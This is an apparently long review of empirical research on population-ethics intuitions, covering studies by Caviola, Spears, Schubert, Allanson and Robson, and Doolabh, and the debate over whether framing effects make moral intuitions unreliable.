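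Suppose someone prefers 1,000 people at +100 to the same population with another 1,000 at +10, but also says that adding people with lives worth living is good. If a researcher asks her to think long and hard about the comparison, she may come to prefer the larger population. If he instead points out that her two views conflict, she may decide that adding such people is not always good. Either outcome would count as her view on reflection. She might also do both in turn, since reflection moved most answers only a little. Among those who reflected on the comparison at +10, the mean answer was still 3.39, so many of them would still have had a conflict to resolve.

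Schoenegger and Grodeck tested the influence of the starting point more directly by showing some participants the principles first and others the cases first. Order made no significant difference to how many people endorsed the Pareto principle, which in its usual form says that a change is an improvement if it benefits someone and harms nobody. It also made no significant difference for the person-affecting principle, which says that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. But there was an elicitation effect for utilitarianism, as fewer people endorsed either of two versions of it when they had judged the cases first.

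The order effect could appear even if both groups end up with the same level of support for a principle, so it doesn't show that people's final views depend on where they start. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of people endorse a principle when they see it before the cases and 40 per cent do when they see it after them. If a third of the first group's supporters revoke it on seeing the cases, and nobody in the second group changes their mind, support ends at 40 per cent in both groups. Schoenegger and Grodeck's interpretation is close to this, as they treat the lower endorsement after cases and the revoking of principles as two signs of the same tendency. To find out whether the starting point has a lasting influence, we need to compare support for each principle in the two orders after everyone has finished revising.

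Reaching the same judgement would still not guarantee consistency. Someone who prefers A to Z can accept any two premises of the two-step argument from A to Z without contradiction, so if she checked her preference against each premise separately, she would find nothing to revise.

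## Judging a whole population or one added person: controlled experiments

In the other five experiments by Caviola and colleagues, people also accepted small steps but rejected the result. Participants in Studies 1a to 1c judged a whole world with both happy and unhappy people, while those in Studies 2a and 2b judged the addition of one person. People seemed to give suffering more weight than happiness when they judged a whole world, but about equal weight when they judged an added person.

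### How many people must be happy

Study 1a had 474 participants. One group imagined a world of 1,000 people, some always extremely happy, with experiences like falling in love, and the rest always extremely unhappy, with experiences like being tortured. They said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that this world existed than not. The mean answer was 76 per cent. The other group imagined that everyone was extremely happy some of the time and extremely unhappy the rest. On average, they said that people would have to be happy 75 per cent of the time.

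On the total view, more than 50 per cent happy people is enough if they are as far above the neutral level as the unhappy people are below it. The average view sets the same threshold, because a population's average is positive whenever its total is. Participants' mean answer of 76 per cent is about three happy people for every unhappy one, so they seem to have given suffering extra weight. But they may just have thought that torture is further from neutral than falling in love.

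Study 1b used the same scale as Study 3b, from −100 to +100, and varied the intensity of both experiences, so we can compare its 356 participants' answers with the total view's threshold.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Share who must be happy on the total view | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy (+100) | Extremely unhappy (−100) | over 50% | 72% |
| Mildly happy (+1) | Mildly unhappy (−1) | over 50% | 65% |
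| Extremely happy (+100) | Mildly unhappy (−1) | about 1% | 62% |
| Mildly happy (+1) | Extremely unhappy (−100) | over 99% | 82% |

Extra weight on suffering cannot explain all four answers. On the total view, 10 people at +100 outweigh 990 people at −1, yet participants wanted about 620 extremely happy people. To justify that, a unit of suffering would have to count about 160 times as much as a unit of happiness. When the happy people were only at +1, participants accepted a world with about 180 people at −100, which would require a unit of suffering to count only about a twentieth as much as a unit of happiness. Many participants probably started from the idea that a clear majority should be happy and adjusted it a little for intensity.

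A positive critical level doesn't fit either. A level of 44 would give the answer of 72 per cent when both experiences are extreme, but it also implies that no number of people at +1 could make a world better than an empty one.

The 278 participants in Study 1c read that the happiness and suffering were both mild and exactly equally intense, so an hour of each would be neutral overall. On average, they required 62 per cent of people to be happy and 60 per cent of time to be happy. Caviola and colleagues conclude that people give suffering somewhat more weight even when they accept that it is no more intense than happiness.

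The statement about equal intensity probably accounts for little of the fall from 76 to 62 per cent. The mean had already fallen to 72 per cent for extreme experiences on the numerical scale and to 65 per cent for mild ones, and the statement came with a further drop of only 3 points. These comparisons are rough because they mostly involve separate samples. None of the changes is clearly a framing effect, since participants who read that the suffering was mild, or no more intense than the happiness, were judging a different world.

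The means also don't show how divided participants were. In Study 1c, the most common answer was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of participants thought 50 or 51 per cent was enough. The rest must have averaged about 67 per cent. When both experiences were mild in Study 1b, only about 20 per cent of participants answered 50 or 51. Stating explicitly that the intensities were equal may therefore have led more people to weigh happiness and suffering equally, even though it barely changed the mean.

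### Pushing a button to create the world

In preliminary studies, Caviola and colleagues found that the ratio of happiness to suffering people required could depend heavily on the framing of the question. Participants required more happiness when asked whether they would push a button to create a world. In one pilot with 172 people, the new world would contain 10 people who generally suffer. The median participant would push the button only if the world also contained 1,000 generally happy people, a ratio of 100 to 1.

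As with Rozin and Royzman's button, some of the difference may be substantive, because participants were judging an action. But the answer format also differed. Pilot participants could name any number of happy people, whereas a participant in Study 1a who wanted a ratio of 100 to 1 had to write 99 per cent. Large ratios probably come to mind more easily when there is no upper limit, which would be an elicitation effect. Caviola and colleagues accept that framing may explain part of the gap.

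In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, Althaus expected such ratios to depend on the exact wording. He predicted that people would answer differently if they weighed happiness against suffering within one life instead of across several, but the averages in Studies 1a and 1c were almost the same either way. He also predicted a difference between "creating" and "preserving" a world, which none of these studies tested. That change would alter the question itself, because a preserved world already has people in it.

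### Adding one person

Many philosophers find it plausible that creating a happy person is morally neutral, a view Caviola and colleagues call the intuition of neutrality. The asymmetry combines this view with the claim that creating an unhappy person is bad. *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics* (Spears, 2019) had tested the asymmetry with questions about having a child. Studies 2a and 2b instead concerned the value of a world before and after someone joins it.

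The newcomer's happiness was +100, −100 or 0, and everyone already in the world was at 0. In Study 2a, 157 participants each judged all three additions to a world of a million people. In Study 2b, 369 participants judged additions to either an empty world or one of 10 billion people. Each judged a happy or an unhappy newcomer, then a neutral one. In the table, 1 means the newcomer makes the world much worse, 4 means the world is equally good, and 7 means the newcomer makes it much better.

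| World before the addition | Happy newcomer | Unhappy newcomer | Neutral newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5.64 | 2.38 | 4.25 |
| 1 million people | 5.06 | 3.08 | 4.23 |
| 10 billion people | 4.74 | 3.14 | 4.04 |

On average, participants rejected both the intuition of neutrality and the asymmetry. In every world, they rated adding the happy newcomer about as far above the midpoint as they rated adding the unhappy one below it. Caviola and colleagues had expected the unhappy newcomer to affect ratings more in Study 2a, but they found no significant difference there or in Study 2b, even after allowing for participants' slight preference for adding a neutral person.

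Ratings were furthest from the midpoint for the empty world, where there was nobody else for the newcomer to affect. Concern about the newcomer's effect on family or society therefore cannot explain those ratings, though it might have influenced the others.

On the total view, a person at +100 adds the same amount to any world. On the average view, she raises the average of a world of 10 billion neutral people by only a hundred-millionth of a point, but gives an empty world an average of 100. Ratings for the world of 10 billion were about half as far from the midpoint as those for the empty world, so participants' answers fit neither view exactly. The effect of world size doesn't show that their judgements were unstable, because the number of existing people matters on the average view.

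### Whether the two sets of answers conflict

Suppose a world contains 700 extremely happy people and 300 extremely unhappy ones. Going by the mean answers in Studies 1a and 1b, this world is not better than nothing, because fewer than 72 per cent of its people are happy. But we can also build it by adding people one at a time to an empty world, starting with 300 happy and 300 unhappy people. If adding a happy person is as good as adding an unhappy person is bad, as the ratings in Studies 2a and 2b suggest, these additions cancel out. We then add the other 400 happy people, each of whom makes the world better. Judged this way, the same world is better than nothing.

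The two verdicts come from the average answers of different people, so no participant is known to have contradicted herself in this way. The argument also requires that happy and unhappy newcomers still balance in a world where some people are in bliss and others in agony, but participants in Studies 2a and 2b judged additions only to empty or neutral worlds.

Caviola and colleagues suggest, much as they did for Study 3d, that people judge a final state differently from a change, considering the whole world in the first case and only the added person in the second. They leave this hypothesis to future research, but their results for the empty world already pose a problem for it. When the first person is added to an empty world, she makes up the entire final state. Participants were therefore comparing a complete world with nothing, as in Study 1a, but their ratings were still symmetrical.

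A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the word "added" is enough to make people think about a change. To test this, one group could judge whether a world of 700 happy and 300 unhappy people is better than an empty world. Another could judge whether adding the same 1,000 people to an empty world would make it better. The outcomes are identical, so a difference between the groups would be a framing effect.

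Another, simpler explanation is that participants in Studies 2a and 2b never had to weigh happiness against suffering, because they rated the happy and unhappy newcomers separately. Someone could give symmetrical ratings, 6 for the happy newcomer and 2 for the unhappy one, and still believe that several happy lives are needed to make up for one miserable life, because two points above the midpoint need not represent the same amount of value as two points below it. Asking whether a world improves when one happy and one unhappy person join it together would avoid this problem.

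### When a world is overall negative

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of these experiments. According to *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Bruers, Treich and Reinstein, 2025), the first evaluator rated the work highly and the second was moderately favourable.

Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, argued that Caviola and colleagues had overlooked one explanation for the apparent contradiction. Studies 1a to 1c measured how much happiness people require to call a world positive overall. According to Reinstein, who published extracts from both evaluations, Bruers suggests also asking how much suffering they require to call it negative overall.

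If participants called a world good when at least 76 per cent of its people were happy, bad when at least 76 per cent were unhappy, and neither in between, they would be treating happiness and suffering alike. That would fit the symmetrical ratings in Studies 2a and 2b. If they instead called a world bad as soon as slightly more than 24 per cent of its people were unhappy, suffering would clearly count for more.

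Study 1b allows a more precise prediction. Participants required 62 per cent of people to be happy before calling a world positive when the happiness was extreme and the suffering mild. If Bruers is right, they should require about 62 per cent to be unhappy before calling a world negative when the suffering is extreme and the happiness mild, and about 82 per cent when the suffering is mild and the happiness extreme.

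Bruers regards this as a possible framing effect, but a person whose answers had a gap in the middle would not be inconsistent. She may think that some mixed worlds are neither overall positive nor overall negative, and so neither better nor worse than nothing. It would be a mistake to treat her threshold for a positive world as the point at which happiness and suffering balance.

### Which other populations are on offer

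Bruers has only weak confidence in the finding that people reject the intuition of neutrality and the asymmetry. He expects their answers to depend on which populations they can choose from. He thinks people may hold the asymmetry more strongly when it would let them avoid a repugnant conclusion, especially after reflection.

This might happen in the stepwise argument from A to Z. Suppose a woman can choose only between A and A+. She prefers A+ because everyone in A gains and the extra people have lives worth living. Then Z becomes available. The 1.99 trillion people at +0.4 in A+ could now be at +1, so she thinks choosing A+ would treat them unfairly. She doesn't want Z either, because it has no excellent lives, so she chooses A instead.

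None of the theories discussed so far allows a third population to reverse the ranking of two others, because the total, average and critical-level views each assign a value to a population regardless of the alternatives. But a consistent theory could make the ranking depend on the whole set of options, in which case adding Z is a substantive change. This dependence is easier to accept in judgements about what someone ought to choose than in judgements about which outcome is better. The woman's complaint about A+ concerns how her choice would treat people, and it is less obvious why the mere possibility of Z should make A+ a worse world.

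Bruers proposes a survey in which people compare two populations, then see a third option and learn about the repugnant or sadistic conclusions that could follow. Participants would therefore get both a new option and an argument they may not have considered. To separate the two effects, researchers could give some participants only the new option and others only the argument. Until someone runs such a study, choice-set dependence remains a hypothesis. Studies 2a and 2b aren't evidence against it, because participants compared each world only with and without the added person.

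### What the answers measure

The second, anonymous evaluator had more basic doubts. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025), the evaluator praises the experiments' design but argues that their utilitarian framework leaves out important parts of human flourishing, which makes the experiments less valid. In Reinstein's extracts, the evaluator questions whether choices between populations mean anything to people who have never had to make one. Participants may have reported intuitions, followed social norms, or answered more or less at random because they had to give an answer.

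As the evaluator notes, this problem affects baseline values more than differences between groups. Random answers would not normally produce different averages for an empty world and a world of 10 billion. But the 76 per cent figure and the judgement that adding a happy person makes a world better are both baseline values. A participant who thought a respectable answer should favour happy people would raise both.

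The evaluator also points out that requiring people to accept the researchers' assumptions removes anyone with good reasons to reject them. This matters less in some studies, such as Study 1c, which excluded only four people for rejecting the claim that the experiences were equally intense. In Study 2b, participants could say that a question made no sense or that they did not know the answer, and fewer than 2 per cent did. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that someone who thought two worlds could not be ranked might not have chosen that option, since they could still find the question meaningful.

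The evaluator also doubts null results from samples that are too small, and the claim of symmetry depends on a null result. In Study 2a, the happy newcomer's rating was 0.14 points further from the midpoint than the unhappy newcomer's. The margin of error was about 0.2 points, so suffering could have counted for only slightly more than happiness, if at all. The estimate for the world of 10 billion in Study 2b is less precise. The unhappy newcomer's rating was 0.12 points further from the midpoint, with a margin of about 0.3. The true difference could be as large as 0.4, which is more than half of the 0.74 points by which the happy newcomer's rating exceeded the midpoint.

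### Extinction and the people who would never exist

If adding happy people makes the world better, human extinction is bad partly because it prevents many happy people from existing. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people take this loss into account. They adapted a thought experiment by Parfit with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone.

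In Study 2b by Schubert and colleagues, 855 Americans ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most gave the expected ranking, with no catastrophe best and extinction worst. Those participants then said whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or between 80 per cent and everyone dying. Someone who counts only the dead should choose the first difference, since 80 per cent is more than the remaining 20. Someone who also counts the people who would have lived later may choose the second. Schubert and colleagues describe people who choose the second as finding extinction uniquely bad.

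Among participants who gave the expected ranking, 19 per cent of those who read only the three outcomes found extinction uniquely bad. The share was 39 per cent in a second group, which was also reminded to consider the long-term consequences: humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future, but would have no future after extinction. It was 67 per cent in a third group, which read that humanity, if it survived, would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression.

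Participants who gave another ranking did not answer the second question. When they are included, the shares are 16, 33 and 60 per cent of each whole group, so leaving them out did not create the pattern. An earlier study with 1,251 British participants produced the same order, with shares of 23, 50 and 77 per cent.

The rise from 19 to 39 per cent is close to a pure framing effect, because the catastrophes were the same and anyone who thought about it would know that extinction leaves humanity without a future. But some participants may have assumed that civilisation could not recover after losing 80 per cent of its people. For them, the reminder that it could would have been new information.

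The further rise to 67 per cent is mainly a response to a substantive difference, because losing a very long and happy future is worse, on the total view and many others, than losing a future like the present. But the researchers also described extinction to this group in stronger terms, adding that "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". This is an obvious consequence of everyone dying, so any effect of mentioning it would be a framing effect. The group also read that humanity would certainly recover from the smaller catastrophe, whereas in the reminder recovery was only possible. The experiment cannot show how much of the increase came from the quality of the future alone.

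Schubert and colleagues put the same questions to people whose main cause was reducing the risk of human extinction or similar catastrophes. Without any prompt, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. Among those who read about the very good future, 35 of 37 did. The longer description probably made little difference because these people had already thought about the long-term future.

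## Surveys and estimated preferences

Most decisions that affect population size are less dramatic than extinction, such as government policies that lead to somewhat more or fewer births, or a couple's decision whether to have another child. Spears (2017), in *Making people happy or making happy people?*, used questionnaires to study how people choose between policies and rank populations that differ in size and average well-being. On average, increasing an option's population made participants more likely to choose it. Many thought that a larger population of people with good lives could be better than a smaller one if average well-being fell only slightly or not at all. Women were less likely than men to choose the larger, less rich population.

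These answers count against the view that extra good lives make no difference to the value of a population. They are weaker evidence for the total view, which can favour the larger population even when its average welfare is substantially lower. Answers also varied between participants and depended on the numbers and the type of question.

### A child's expected happiness

In his later study of the asymmetry, Spears described a happy couple who had two children and had not decided whether to conceive a third. Participants recruited through Mechanical Turk considered seven facts, for example that the child would have an especially good life, that it would have a life not worth living, or that it would be good at sports. They said whether each fact was an ethical reason to have the child, an ethical reason not to, or irrelevant. In a second version, other participants considered only the good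 life and the bad life, and answered on a nine-point scale.

| What participants thought mattered | First version (232 people) | Second version (186 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both the good life and the bad life | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Only the bad life (the asymmetry) | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Only the good life | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Neither | 8.6% | 7.0% |

Few people endorsed the asymmetry, which agrees with the symmetrical ratings Caviola and colleagues later found for adding one person to a world. But the question here was about reasons for acting, not which world is better.

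The order of the questions affected the answers. In the first version, 80 per cent of those who considered the bad life first thought that both facts mattered, compared with 68 per cent of those who considered the good life first. Spears had expected this, because someone who has just called misery a reason against having a child is likely to compare the two cases. But support for the asymmetry was only 5 points higher when the good life came first, a difference that chance could easily explain. The second version gives clearer evidence, since the extra weight people gave the bad life was significantly greater when they considered the good life first.

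Participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and participants must work out the price of the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5. The order of the questions seemed to affect mainly people who did badly on the test. Spears estimates that, in the first version, considering the good life first lowered the share who thought both facts mattered by 27 percentage points among people who solved no puzzles and by 2 points among those who solved all three. This difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

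Spears thinks these results fit the idea that some people are drawn to the asymmetry but abandon it when they reflect. But his estimates show that, among people who considered the bad life first, those with higher scores were less likely to think that the good life mattered. Good reasoners' answers depended less on which life they considered first, which is different from favouring the total view.

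In another experiment, 426 people each judged a child whose life would be at a randomly chosen step on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best). With each step up, the share who called the child's quality of life a reason to have the child rose by about 5 percentage points, and the share who called it a reason not to fell by about 9. The steeper fall may mean that people give misery more weight, or only that the ladder's steps are not evenly spaced. People who took the reflection test first were somewhat more responsive to differences between good lives, but again the evidence was weak (p = .077). In a final experiment with 264 people, stating that the parents and everyone else would be just as well off either way made no difference to the answers.

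### Letting participants create a population

Allanson and Robson let participants decide how well off people would be and, in some cases, whether they would exist. They used the answers of 115 British adults from Prolific, each of whom worked through 22 problems. In each problem, the participant used sliders to divide a budget between two groups of millions of people. Everyone would live for 80 years, with health between 0 (the worst the participant could imagine) and 100 (the best). While participants chose, the screen showed total, average and minimum health in bold.

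The groups often differed in how much they gained from the same resources. Suppose two equally large groups start at a health of 10 and the budget is 90. Each unit raises health by 1 point in the first group and by a quarter of a point in the second. Spending everything on the first group gives health levels of 100 and 10. Giving 72 units to the second group and 18 to the first brings both to 28, so the groups are equal but their average health is much lower. When the groups differed this much, participants gave at least 80 per cent of the budget to the less productive group in more than half of cases.

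The groups were the same size in the first five problems and different sizes in the next five. In the last twelve, only one group existed at the start. Participants could spend the whole budget on that group, or tick a box to create a second group with a health of 0 and share the budget between the two. They created the second group in 769 of 1,380 cases. Six people never did so and 19 always did.

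### The welfare function

Allanson and Robson assume that each participant tries to maximise a measure of social welfare, W. Since everyone lives equally long, we can write it in terms of health alone:

- W = N^β × (E − τ)
- E = (Σ sⱼ × hⱼ^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε))

Here N is the number of people, sⱼ is the share of them in group j, and hⱼ is that group's health. E is the level of health that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. Three numbers describe a participant's preferences:

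- **Inequality aversion (ε).** When ε is 0, E is simply average health. As ε rises, E falls towards the health of the worst-off group. For two equal groups at 100 and 10, E is 55 when ε is 0 and about 10.2 when ε is 31.
- **Total against average (β).** When β is 1, W is proportional to the number of people, as on the total view. When β is 0, the number of people makes no difference. Values in between give population size some weight, but less than proportional weight.
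- **Critical level (τ).** When β is 1 and ε is 0, τ works exactly like the critical level in the formula for critical-level views, with health in place of welfare.

In one problem, 2 million people start at a health of 40, and the participant can create another 3 million. The budget is 30, and each unit raises either group's health by 1 point. If the participant doesn't create the second group, the first reaches 70. If the participant creates the second group and gives it the whole budget, there are 2 million people at 40 and 3 million at 30. The table shows W for both choices, with population in millions.

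| Preferences | One group | Both groups | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, τ = 0, ε = 0 | 140 | 170 | Create |
| β = 1, τ = 0, ε = 31 | 140 | 153 | Create |
| β = 1, τ = 20, ε = 0 | 100 | 70 | Do not create |
| β = 0, τ = 0, ε = 0 | 70 | 34 | Do not create |

Participants don't follow any formula exactly, so the model allows for two kinds of error. In the first ten problems, each participant's division of the budget varies randomly around their ideal one, by an amount that differs from person to person. Allanson and Robson use these problems to estimate ε, then hold it fixed while they estimate β and τ from the last twelve.

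The second kind of error affects the decision to create a group. If W₁ is the value of the best outcome with one group and W₂ the value of the best outcome with both, the probability of creating the second group is 1/(1 + e^((W₁ − W₂)/σ)). This probability is 50 per cent when the two values are equal, 73 per cent when creating the group is better by σ, and 95 per cent when it is better by 3σ. A participant with a small σ nearly always picks the option with the higher value under the formula, while one with a very large σ chooses almost at random. Each person's estimated β, τ and σ are the values that make their twelve decisions most likely.

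### What the estimates mean

Allanson and Robson excluded people whose answers the model fitted no better than random choices, which left estimates for 79 participants. Of these, 63.3 per cent maximised total welfare (β = 1), 21.5 per cent maximised average welfare (β = 0), and the rest were in between. The critical level was zero for 45.6 per cent and positive for the others. All but one participant were averse to inequality, most strongly so (median ε = 31).

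With only 79 participants, the margin of error on the 63.3 per cent is about 11 points either way, even if the model classified everyone correctly. The figures for critical levels have a more basic problem. When β is 0, the formula subtracts τ from both options, so τ cannot affect people's choices and cannot be estimated from them. Allanson and Robson report that 94.1 per cent of those who maximise average welfare have a positive critical level, but this figure is not evidence of their views. Among the other 62 participants, 35 (56 per cent) had a critical level of zero.

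Maximising "total welfare" in this model also differs from holding the total view. Suppose three people have health levels of 40, 50 and 60, and we add a fourth at 10. Total health rises from 150 to 160. But with β at 1, τ at 0 and the median aversion to inequality, W falls from about 124 to 42, because E falls almost to the fourth person's level. Allanson and Robson used their estimates to calculate which of four policies each participant would prefer. The policy with these four people had the most total health, but by their calculations no participant would prefer it. Many participants classified as maximising total welfare would therefore reject additions that the total view favours, much as participants in Study 3d often did when the extra people were at +10.

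Allanson and Robson also used the estimates to test a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, adding people with a health of 1 to the same four people. For 53 per cent of participants, no number of extra people would make this population better than all the alternatives. The researchers conclude that most people find the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant, but with 79 participants the true share could easily be below half.

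Nobody judged such a population directly, and the result depends heavily on the formula. If β is positive and τ is zero, W grows without limit as more people at a health of 1 are added, so enough of them will outweigh anything. The model therefore counts all 35 participants with those estimates as accepting the conclusion, although their choices involved groups of at most 50 million. A health of 1 is also close to the worst the participant can imagine, and many people would not consider 80 years of it worth living. Someone who rejects this population may simply place the neutral level above 1.

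### Why the answers lean towards the total

Even with these qualifications, most of Allanson and Robson's participants gave weight to the number of people, whereas those who compared two described populations in Studies 3c and 3d often favoured the better average. One possible reason is that Allanson and Robson displayed the total, while participants in Study 3b often could not work it out. But the screen showed the average just as prominently, so the display does not obviously favour the total.

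The sliders may matter more, because participants who disliked a large gap between the groups could often use them to reduce it. In Study 3c, the larger population had a fixed, lower level of happiness, and participants could only accept or reject it. The tick box also presented the second group as an addition to existing people. The general question in Study 3d did much the same, and participants' answers to it were closer to the total view.

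The problems came in a fixed order because each stage was more complicated than the last. By the time participants could leave a group out, they had spent ten problems sharing a budget between two groups. Some may have kept sharing out of habit, or felt that an empty place on the screen was unfair to somebody. Changing the order would test this, though new participants would need more training before they could start with the hardest problems.

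The two samples also came from different countries, but nationality probably does not explain the difference. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an unpublished survey of 198 members of the British public, in which 69 per cent preferred a population of 2 million people living 100 years to one of 64 million living 75 years. The larger population would live 24 times as many years in total. The preference for fewer, longer lives was weaker when lives were already very long, with only 52 per cent choosing 2 million people living 200 years over a larger population with shorter lives.

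### Mosquitoes and contraception

The health setting may also have influenced participants, since people have views about medicine and fairness that have little to do with population size. Two surveys about the Zika virus show how strongly such views can affect answers. Infection during pregnancy can severely disable the child. Mosquito control prevents this without intentionally changing who is born, while contraception lets women delay pregnancy until the danger has passed, so they have different children. Delaying pregnancy raises what Parfit called the non-identity problem. It seems bad if a disabled child is born when a healthy one could have been born later, but if the disabled child's life is worth living, being born has not made that child worse off.

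In *Zika, contraception and the non‐identity problem*, Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues (2017) asked 93 people, nearly all of them American, to choose between mosquito control and contraception. Most preferred mosquito control, even when both would prevent the same number of cases. Explaining the non-identity problem made no significant difference to their preferences, so their choices may not show that they care more about helping particular individuals than about ensuring that whoever is born is healthy.

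*Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?* (Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger survey, in which 763 readers of the online magazine *Aeon* could explain their choices. At first, 52 per cent preferred mosquito repellent and 37 per cent preferred contraception. Explaining the non-identity problem shifted answers slightly towards repellent, but only 135 people mentioned the problem in their reasons, and 116 of them said it had not influenced them. The most common reason for preferring repellent was that contraception would limit reproductive freedom. Among those who preferred contraception, 20 per cent said it would be more effective, although they had been told that the two were equally effective and cost the same.

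The same participants judged two other cases in which a different choice would have led to different people being born. They agreed quite strongly that using up natural resources would be wrong because of its effect on life in the distant future (averaging 2.5 on a scale where 1 is "strongly agree" and 7 is "strongly disagree"). They were undecided about a 14-year-old girl who has a child now instead of waiting and having a different child with a better start in life (4.1). Doolabh and colleagues suggest that many people already had opinions about conservation but not about deliberate teenage pregnancy. The cases also differ in ways that could matter morally, such as how many people are affected, so the different answers could be consistent.

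If Doolabh and colleagues had recorded only participants' choices, an analyst fitting a statistical model to them could have mistaken concern about women's freedom for a preference about who should exist. The same mistake is possible with sliders and tick boxes. For example, a participant who creates the second group because excluding it feels unfair may appear to be maximising total welfare.

### One preference behind noisy answers

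Allanson and Robson's method assumes that each participant has a single set of preferences throughout the experiment and that departures from it are random. This is a reasonable way to deal with slips and momentary changes of mind. If someone creates a group in one problem but not in an almost identical one, the model can treat one of the answers as a mistake. But it has to estimate each person's β, τ and σ from twelve yes-or-no answers, so these estimates are bound to be rough.

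The assumption also affects whose preferences the results describe. The analysis excluded 30 of the 115 participants because the model explained their decisions about creating groups no better than chance. Some may have answered carelessly or had no stable view. Others may have had a stable view that the formula cannot express, such as a belief in an ideal population size. These exclusions did not produce the lean towards total welfare, since the remaining participants were more likely than the excluded ones to maximise average welfare.

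A framing effect that is present in every problem would show up in the model's estimate of a participant's preferences, not as random error. For example, if the bold total on the screen makes her care more about numbers, it does so in all twelve problems. She could answer with perfect consistency and still have a different β on a screen that showed only averages.

A comparison within the experiment suggests that people's answers depend on how they are asked. In a questionnaire, participants stated the minimum health a person would need for them to bring that person into existence. The average answer was 48, and only about 4 per cent of participants answered below 10, yet the model estimated a critical level of zero for nearly half of those analysed. Among the 79 people in the main analysis, the estimated critical levels explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in the stated ones.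 Allanson and Robson find the direction of the relationship reassuring but acknowledge that a precise critical level is hard to determine. The questions also differ in substance, because creating a group in the experiment used resources that could have gone to existing people, whereas the questionnaire mentioned nobody else. But that difference should have made participants more willing to create someone in the questionnaire, where they in fact required better health.

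Randomly assigning participants to see only totals, only averages or both would test the assumption directly. If β were the same in each group, it would be more plausible that the model measures something stable. If β differed, collecting more answers with one display would only make the estimate of preferences under that display more precise, and anyone combining those preferences into a social ranking would first have to choose a display.

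## Does instability make these judgements unreliable?

Someone who ranks two populations one way, and then the other way when only the wording changes, must be wrong at least once. The American philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that framing effects undermine moral intuitions quite generally. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument in five steps:

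1. If we form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and we ought to know this, we are not justified in holding them unless we can confirm them by inference.
2. Moral intuitions are unreliable wherever framing affects them.
3. Framing affects them in a wide range of circumstances.
4. We ought to know that it does.
5. So in those circumstances we are not justified in holding our moral intuitions unless we can confirm them by inference.

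We confirm an intuition by inference when we derive it from something else we believe. Sinnott-Armstrong argues against moral intuitionism, the view that we can be justified in believing some moral claims without any such support. Most people who judge that A is better than Z find it obvious and do not argue for it. His argument implies that this obviousness is not enough to justify the judgement, though the judgement could still be true.

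### How many judgements change

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise but thinks the second is too strong. Eyesight sometimes misleads us, yet we are still justified in believing most of what we see, and a framing effect that changed one judgement in a hundred would be no more worrying. She therefore counts an intuition as unreliable only if a frame is sufficiently likely to determine it. A frame determines an intuition if the person would have formed an inconsistent belief had only the frame been different. The third premise then becomes the quantitative claim that, in many circumstances, frames are sufficiently likely to determine our intuitions.

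She estimates how many people's judgements depend on the frame by subtracting one group's percentage from the other's. If 90 per cent of people call an act right under one frame and 20 per cent do under another, she infers that the frame determines the judgement of 70 per cent.

The minimum rate of error from framing alone is half the gap between the groups. Suppose 60 per cent of one group agree with a statement and 40 per cent of a similar group agree with an equivalent one. At least 20 per cent of people would then answer the two statements differently. Both statements have the same correct answer, so each of these people would be right about one and wrong about the other. If half of them see each statement, half of them answer wrongly, which is 10 per cent of everyone.

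The total error in this example is much larger. If the correct answer is yes, 40 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second are wrong, and if it is no, the figures are reversed. Either way, half of all answers are wrong. If only 20 per cent of people change their answers between the two statements, they account for 10 percentage points of that error, and the other 40 come from people who would give the same wrong answer to both.

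Demaree-Cotton found 30 comparisons in which the frame made a difference. The gaps between frames ranged from 4 to 40 percentage points and averaged 20, so on average 80 per cent of judgements would have stayed the same. She thinks this is probably reliable enough to give an intuition some initial justification, and notes that Sinnott-Armstrong's example of an unacceptable chance of error is 45 per cent. But a judgement that stays the same can still be wrong, so the 80 per cent figure measures stability rather than accuracy. By the calculation above, an average gap of 20 points implies an error rate of at least 10 per cent and sets no upper limit.

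Demaree-Cotton's comparisons also provide little evidence about wording. Twenty-six of them test order effects, which count as elicitation effects here. In the other four, the person acting was either "you" or someone called Jim or John. She doubts that this difference is morally irrelevant, since you know more about your own motives and abilities than about Jim's. She left out Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem because it asks which programme people favour rather than what is morally right.

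### A larger review

McDonald, Graves and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, object to the subtraction in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021). They argue that a gap between two groups does not give the chance that a frame determines a randomly chosen person's judgement. In the example above, 60 per cent of people might agree only with the first statement and the other 40 per cent only with the second. Everyone's answer would then depend on the frame, though the gap would still be 20 points. To find out how many people change their answers, researchers have to give the same people both versions, which they did in only 19 of the 109 articles that McDonald and colleagues reviewed.

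Their review combines 146 experiments with almost 50,000 participants. In each, researchers described the same options either positively, for instance as lives saved, or negatively, as lives lost. When different groups saw the two descriptions, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the published record, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.22.

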